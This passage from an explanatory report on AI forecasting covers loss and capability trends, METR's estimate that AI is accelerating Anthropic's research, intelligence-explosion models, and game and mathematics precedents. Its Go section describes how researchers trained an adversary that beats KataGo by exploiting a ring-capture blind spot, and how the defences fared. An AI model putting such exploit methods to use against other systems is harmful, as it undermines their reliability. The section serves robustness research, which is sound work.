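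Something similar may have happened with reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series of forum posts begun in 2024) points out that the 2024 break Epoch AI found in the ECI was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was later to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. If so, the two accelerations came from two companies adopting the same method at different times, not from the whole field speeding up twice.

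If gw and nostalgebraist are both right, OpenAI was late with pretraining and Anthropic was late with reasoning, and each sped up by catching up, which can happen only once. Someone who thought OpenAI's progress had only been delayed would average its rate over the whole period since GPT-3.5, which gives a fall in loss of roughly 0.05 a year. Two more years at that rate would lower the loss by about 0.1, compared with 0.04 at the old slope and 0.31 at the new one.

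But the sharp fall had not obviously ended by November. OpenAI's unreleased model had a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, whereas a company that was only catching up should slow down once it has used up its backlog. Results from the next few models should distinguish between the two explanations better than any further analysis of the same 13 models.

### Why the ECI shows no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the time corresponding to the sevenfold change in slope, although a change that large should show up in test results if lower loss makes models more capable. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written-out reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores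 even when loss hardly changes, and on both indexes, models can write a great deal before they answer.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year. Before 2026, 2 of those points come from lower loss and 12 from better use of output. In 2026, 10 come from lower loss and 4 from better use of output. The loss curve would bend sharply in 2026, but the ECI would keep rising at the same rate.

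The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI's models did change in this way when it introduced reasoning. But it requires one kind of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, and by a similar amount. That might happen if a company moved researchers and computing power from one to the other, but it might also be a coincidence that won't last. METR presents the idea as a possibility, in a format that gets less review than its reports. One could test it by allowing every model only a short answer. If the explanation is right, the scores should then show a break in early 2026.

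Kaplan objects to limits based on loss for a related reason. Such limits would miss the large gains from reinforcement learning, which show up in the ECI but hardly at all in loss.

Ivanov estimated how much improvement a forecast based on loss alone would miss, using 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 that range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The loss of the pretrained model and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

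At 6.9 points a year, models with the same loss would gain about 21 ECI points in three years, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The result might also change if companies limited loss, because they would put more effort into everything else. They could even raise a model's loss deliberately. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains one, but can otherwise be just as capable.

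## How do forecasts get from human level to far above it?

Trends in loss, test scores and task length don't show when a system would become much better than the best human, so forecasters need a way to extrapolate beyond human performance to predict when that will happen. Some measure the gap between an ordinary professional and a top one, then use that gap as a unit for measuring progress above the top professional. Others calculate how much faster AI would improve once AI systems did the research. The most detailed forecasts do both.

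### The human range as a ruler

Suppose AI needs a hundredfold increase in effective compute to go from matching a typical chemist to matching the best one. A forecaster who uses the human range as a unit of measurement assumes that another hundredfold increase would take AI as far above the best chemist as the best chemist is above the typical one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each hundredfold increase takes two years.

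Forecasting AI capability far above human level requires a unit that still makes sense beyond the best human. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares two such units, rank and standard deviations. An AI system six orders of magnitude above the best human in rank would probably come first among a million times as many people. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and one in 740 is more than three above it.

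Measuring ability by rank gives different forecasts from measuring it in standard deviations. On a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion is about 6.0 above. A millionfold improvement in rank therefore adds less than three standard deviations. Redwood Research prefers standard deviations because rank seems too conservative near the top of the human range and beyond it.

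At high enough levels, however, the unit describes an ability that no person could have. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10¹⁹ would be nine standard deviations above the average, and roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived. "Nine standard deviations" therefore extends the scale beyond the human range, much like an ECI of 300. The size of the unit also depends on whom the forecaster counts as typical. The median researcher at a leading AI company is already exceptional, so the gap between that person and the best researcher is smaller than the gap between an average programmer and the best programmer.

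### The AI Futures Model

The best-known forecast that uses this ruler is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a simulation released in December 2025 and updated several times since. The forecasters enter a range for each parameter, and the program simulates many possible futures with values drawn from those ranges.

Each run starts from projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff. Research makes the company's software more efficient, and effective compute is training computation multiplied by that efficiency.

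The next milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the forecasters chose the 80% time horizon that such a system would need, extended METR's trend to that horizon, and read off the effective compute at that point. As effective compute grows toward that level, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve. More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, though experiments also need computation.

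The model uses the range of human ability to measure research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. In the model, the best human researcher is about three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment. AI research taste improves as effective compute grows, and it keeps improving on the same scale after it passes the best human. At nine standard deviations, the multiplier would be 3.7³, or about 51 times the median researcher and 14 times the best one. The model also caps taste, so the actual figure is somewhat lower.

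Better coding and better taste speed up research, which raises effective compute, which improves coding and taste again. The forecasters read three later milestones off this loop:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks that people do with their minds.
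- An artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans, by a factor of two, than the best humans are above the median professional, again at virtually all such tasks.

If the best professional is three standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is at nine, twice as far above the best professional as the best is above the median. This definition is precise and gives simulations a threshold they can reach, but the factor of two is a convention. A system above the best human by just one such gap might already transform science, while a lead of three gaps might make little difference in a field where the best people are close to perfect.

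### Data and judgement in the model

Only some of the parameters come from measurements. The table lists the ones that matter most for the dates.

| Quantity | Value | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months, later 4 to 4.5 | METR's data, plus a choice of period |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | three years, later one | judgement |
| Whether each doubling is easier than the last | varies by forecaster | mostly judgement |
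| How much AI speeds up coding now | 2 times | conflicting studies and surveys |
| Speed-up from an Automated Coder | 20 times | judgement |
| Research taste, best against median | 3.7 times | mostly judgement |
| Growth of AI research taste | varies by forecaster | mostly judgement |

The third row can outweigh all the data. METR's Thomas Kwa found that it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and gave this as a reason for building the much simpler model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

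Judgement also accounts for part of the first revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's new tasks and new models had shortened the estimated doubling time, but Kokotajlo had also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of the shift at four months per doubling.

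By August the forecasters had found a starting point they liked better than the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time needed = log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These values give log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings and an Automated Coder in May 2028. The present uplift is the weakest of these estimates. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other values, a present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029, and an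 uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

Lifland and colleagues also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo's versions of all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is only weak support because the same people chose the thresholds for all three. The forecasters' overall medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Eli Lifland), with Brendan Halstead's at January 2029. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

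### When AI does the research

Automating research could take AI well beyond the human range even if nobody built more computers. Whether progress would then speed up or slow down depends on what economists call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

To double efficiency once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, software that is twice as efficient also runs twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

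time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the last. If it is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
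|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30 months | 13 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12 months | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 10 months | 13 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 months, so *r* would eventually have to fall as software approached physical limits.

Estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above it. In *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with considerable uncertainty. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and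 about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

I would not put much weight on a median of 1.2 when the range is this wide.

The historical figures also reflect growth in computing power, which rose along with the number of researchers. Attributing all the gains to researchers overestimates how much progress they would make if hardware stayed fixed.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If a company had a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. This is the main objection to the feedback argument. To include it in the equation, suppose research output depends on labour raised to a power λ, with experiments making up the rest. The ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/*r* − λ). With *r* at 1.5 and λ at one half, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the last,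 compared with 0.79 times without this change. At this value of λ, progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2.

The usual reply is that more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a given model takes half the computation, the company can run twice as many experiments, which restores the original equation. This reply fails if the useful experiments must be done at the scale of the largest models, because the computation they need grows with the models.

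In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether research labour can replace computation. In their basic model, it could do so fairly easily. When they assumed that experiments must grow in scale with the largest models, the two became complements, so extra researchers soon stop helping unless computation also increases. The data were not enough to determine which assumption is right, and whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on the answer.

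### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all of this was theory. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the first detailed outside attempt to measure the feedback inside a leading company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

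The headline estimate that progress is about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks, and the public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The slope increased by a factor of 1.9, with a statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range, 1.3 to 3, because it allows for more than statistical error. Estimates vary from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

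METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part an outsider would most want to check.

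The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

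### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps.

Effective compute grows partly because companies add computation, which AI researchers do not affect. In Kwa's simple model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computation grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 169-fold a year. If computation still grows 2.6-fold, software efficiency must grow 65-fold, which is 2.6 times as fast as before on the same scale and within Cotra's own range of 2 to 3 times.

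Labour is also only one input to better software. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the same pace requires more and more labour. Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

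The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Kwa's model gives labour a weight of at most 0.35. At 0.35, software improves 2.6 times as fast only with about 15 times the labour, and at 0.2 it needs more than a hundred times. A hundredfold uplift is hard to believe for 2026, so either computation limits research less than Kwa assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

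### Other explanations for the acceleration

If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, that method could have caused the doubling, and AI researchers would have contributed little to it.

This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together, because the others had already made their gains, which made their earlier trend faster. METR suggests other reasons for the gap, either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. A late start also fits METR's view that other factors contributed in 2025. It explains the pace in autumn 2026 less well, since that was a year after the change, though METR's reasons for attributing most of that pace to AI are redacted.

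dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the points quite well. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Hiring may have helped too. Of 11 researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

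These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should fall back towards the rest of the field as the gains from reinforcement learning run out. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training computation that its share may be impossible to double again. If AI labour is the cause, each new model should speed up work on the next.

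### 2027 or 2032

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their methods produce the following dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

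| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight line through research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Growing uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods use information from one company. The last row also keeps only the runs that had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, which were fewer than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three. In those runs, many uncertain parameters happen to favour fast progress. The selection picks the wrong futures if the true figure is 1.3, and even if it is 1.7, a model that gave it such a low probability may be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues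 looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

Kwa's model from February 2026 gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and Kwa calls their values educated guesses. The central quantity is *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and their work limits the pace of research, so AI multiplies research labour by 1 / (1 − *f*). If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each remaining one, and at 99%, a hundred times as much. The share follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute and never reaches 100%.

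Kwa chose cautious assumptions, with no separate role for research taste and no full automation. Even so, in most runs software becomes at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. No one can test METR's simpler model against past data, because AI did too little research before 2025.

Kwa's model gives different dates from the AI Futures Project's uplift method, but the two share an assumption. Uplift is 1 / (1 − *f*), so uplift minus one equals *f* / (1 − *f*), which grows exponentially on Kwa's S-curve whenever effective compute does. Lifland and colleagues assumed the same about coding in August. Kwa put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. From the middle of that range, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.6 to 99 for *f* to reach 99%, which takes 7.4 doublings. Getting there by mid-2032 means one doubling about every 11 months, whereas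 Kokotajlo assumed one every five months.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast uplift is growing, and the answer depends on how high uplift was by November 2026. The next table keeps Kwa's starting point and assumes steady exponential growth since then.

| Labour uplift in November 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | May 2034 |
| 3 | 5.8 months | July 2029 |
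| 10 | 2.6 months | August 2027 |

Kwa's cautious model gives almost the same date as the AI Futures Project with Cotra's uplift of 10, but a date even later than the original one with an uplift of 2. In a July 2026 METR *Note*, Kwa argued that coding tools alone plausibly gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, because contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. That makes the top row unlikely, but the dates in the other rows still differ by two years.

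### What happens after full automation

A forecast of when AI research will be automated does not give a date for superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two and thinks METR's findings are much more informative about the first. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: a higher ECI increases research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises ECI.

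The link from ECI to labour now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate rise in scores brought a large rise in useful work. The evidence is weaker for the link from labour to total effort. Progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strictest versions of the objection about experiments. But computation could still become the limit when AI labour is a hundred times as abundant, which is the version Davidson always found most plausible.

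The last link, from effort to ECI, depends on *r*. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain why the same effort produced more progress. One possible explanation is that research is more productive than people had assumed, with reinforcement learning as an example. A sceptic about AI labour should therefore raise their estimate of how much ECI rises with effort, although a method that a company can adopt only once is weak evidence about the returns to later research.

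Davidson concludes that an accelerating feedback loop has become more likely but remains uncertain. The AI Futures Project is more confident that one will occur. Even without such a loop, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. That would raise the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year to between 28 and 42. For comparison, GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 were released more than three years apart and differ by 36 points.

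## What happened in games and mathematics once machines passed people?

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI researchers far better than the best human. But in chess and Go, machines passed the best players years ago and kept improving, so we can check whether a trend from below human level would have predicted what came next. A similar check has been possible in parts of mathematics since 2026.

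### Chess and Go across the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner, but that figure comes from a chart that gives no source. Later ratings are more reliable because the Swedish Chess Computer Association runs thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. Its list starts in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

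| Year | Program | Rating | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2020 | best on the Swedish list | 3,558 | 47 |

The chess program Rybka passed the best human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2,851, in 2006. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one short match doesn't prove a higher rating. By that measure, machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human.

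The trend hardly changed when programs reached the human level. A straight line through the 1984 and 2006 ratings gives 3,711 for 2020, 153 points above the actual rating of 3,558, which the line reaches three years early. That is a good result for a 14-year extrapolation to ratings no person had reached. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* likewise found roughly linear progress from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, worth about four years of progress, came in 2008, when the Swedish testers moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared.

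Chess also allows a rough test of the human range as a unit for forecasting. AI Impacts puts professional level at about 2,200 Elo, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. On the same straight line, machines covered those 682 points in about 12 years and the next 676 in about 14. Forecasting with the professional range as a unit would therefore have worked well, at least in Elo points and calendar years.

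Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, from before 1987 to 2017 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020), which plots the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other, shows that progress was uneven. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo search, which judges a move by trying out many continuations, and ratings then rose slowly until 2012. Ratings on the full 19×19 board jumped when deep learning arrived in 2016. A forecast made in 2012 by extending the slow trend would have put superhuman Go much too late.

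The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so its record has a gap just before the jump. Matches against rated humans fill part of the gap, but their results reflect bigger computers as well as better programs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) lists a 2014 event played on two-core laptops and AlphaGo's match of October 2015, which used 1,202 processors. On the small 9×9 board, Yamashita saw little improvement even after deep learning, perhaps because programs had less room to improve there.

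### Ratings earned against other machines

A chess program gets a rating of 3,558 almost entirely by playing other programs. Taken at face value, that rating means Carlsen at his peak would have an expected score of 2% against it, or about four draws and no wins in a hundred games. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and its developers call rating it on a human scale "an almost impossible task", because a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

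Ratings from different groups of opponents are also hard to compare. The best program on the May 2026 blitz list of CCRL (2026), another group of testers, was rated 3,792. The difference between that and the Swedish rating of 3,558 does not measure six years of progress, because the opponents, hardware and time limits differ.

Draws can also make a new version look only slightly better than the old one, even if it never loses to it. In a forum post titled *HERT book is drawish*, a tester had two versions of Stockfish each play 500 games against a copy of itself from the same set of openings. Stockfish 11 drew 71% of its games, and the much stronger Stockfish 16.1 drew 94%. If a new program never loses to the old one but draws a share *d* of the games, its score is 1 − *d*/2. Its lead can therefore be at most about 104 Elo points with 71% draws, and about 21 with 94%.

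Draws shrink the Elo difference between two engines. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, where the winner leads by about 60 Elo points but would lead by about 390 if the draws didn't count. Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favour one side, which makes the Elo differences larger. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on the choice of openings.

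One participant in the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time* was stunned that doubling a chess program's thinking time still gained it more than 70 Elo points, as it had 20 years earlier, when programs were 1,000 points weaker. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, replied that an Elo difference loses most of its meaning if play at the top becomes drastically different, for instance because nearly every game is a draw. The straight line in chess ratings is therefore stronger evidence about who beats whom than it is that the quality of play improved by equal steps.

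### A controlled extrapolation with Hex

The history of computer chess can't be rerun, but Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, set up something closer to an experiment using the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

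Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing itself. The models varied in size and length of training. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play about 700 million games to rate them. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure every model's distance from it.

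On each board, the best rating for a given amount of computation stayed flat near random play, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computation, and flattened again at perfect play. On the rising part, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 (7⁶) times as much as a 3×3 board.

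Jones then fitted the curve to only the smaller boards and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell roughly exponentially as Jones added board sizes to the fit. There were no sudden spikes where a model seemed to hit on a key insight, though Jones had thought these were possible.

Jones's Hex study is about the best evidence that results on easy problems can predict results on much harder ones. But Jones had advantages that AI forecasters lack. Jones knew where the top of the scale was and built it into the curve, and chose the curve's shape after trying several. Jones also warns that the smoothness might be specific to Hex and its simple rules. A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), reports similar regularities for Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, though some hold over only part of the range.

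### How a weak player beat KataGo

Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. That assumption failed for KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs normally do, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network to see how KataGo would respond to a position, but could not see the network's internal values. Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones once it won often enough. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

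The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how far it searches ahead). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The program that scored 97.3% against KataGo won by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. The program otherwise played Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. A 97.3% score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, so a program that loses to amateurs would rank far above one that beats professionals.

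Humans could exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions typical of the attack. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

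| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After nine rounds of training, the adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking any particular attack took little effort, but so did finding a new one. The adversary took less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat.

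Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually vulnerable. Still, Go systems are trained entirely to beat an opponent, and KataGo's average play was far above the human level. An extrapolated rating predicts a system's results against opponents like those it has already met. Even if it predicts the average result correctly, it can be wrong about results against an opponent who looks for the system's worst mistake.

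### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Four months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given value.

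The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), within a day volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

The contest scores gave almost no indication of how far AI systems were from this proof, because the contest was saturated. The ECI would not have helped either, since a problem that no system has solved could be slightly or vastly harder than anything solved so far.

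Harder tests had the same limitation. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports. A mark like that would not lead many people to expect the Riemann hypothesis to fall within five months. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had put the chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of the year at 10%. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of those seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.)

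The comparison is partly unfair to the tests because the conditions were so different. Olympiad contestants get nine hours for six problems, all of which have fairly short solutions that the organisers already know. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work and that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. It is unclear how much of the gap between June and November came from better models and how much from expert guidance and a far larger budget. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October is more informative on this point, since most of them came from a single prompt.

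A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. A test counts every wrong answer, while a company can try thousands of open problems and announce only the ones it solves. A system with a 2% chance of solving each of 10,000 problems would produce about 200 new results while failing on about 98% of the problems. Famous proofs show what AI can do at its best, but they don't give forecasters a success rate to extrapolate.

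### Records for elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank also advanced that year, but by much less. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinitely many solutions in fractions (a curve with only finitely many has rank 0). Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank.

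Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell, an engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the old record in days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by mid-November, searchers had looked through roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found thousands of rank at least 30 or 31, but only three of rank at least 32.

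All these curves came from a technique that Elkies devised in 2006. Searchers used AI to apply the same idea on a far larger scale, and one of them, Samuel Li, found new families of curves to search. If rank 33 is again about a thousand times rarer, they would have to search about 300 times as many curves to expect to find one. Nobody knows whether rank has an upper limit. Lewis Combes, one of the mathematicians involved, had half-expected a new record every week after August and saw no hint that anyone had a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

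Overall progress in AI mathematics was a poor guide to which problems would be solved. A forecast that extended the previous 18 years would have been wrong about August, and extending the August pace would then have led to a badly wrong forecast for elliptic curves. Yet the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians would have called far harder than raising a record by one, was solved that same November.

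### Clear rules, cheap checking and unlimited practice

Chess, Go and Hex have exact rules, and a win means the same thing at 1,600 Elo as at 3,600. The training signal does not depend on human judgement, so it can stay the same when a program passes the best person. That is probably the main reason the trend in chess ratings changed so little when programs passed the human level. Clear rules remove only one reason for a trend to break, however. Go has them too, and its trend changed sharply when a better method arrived.

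Quick, automatic checking makes long chains of work possible. Lean identifies which lines fail in 17 million lines of proof, so a system can try those lines again and its errors do not pile up. Checking also gives forecasters many reliable measurements. Jones could run about a thousand games a second on one graphics card, which is why the Hex curves were precise enough to extend.

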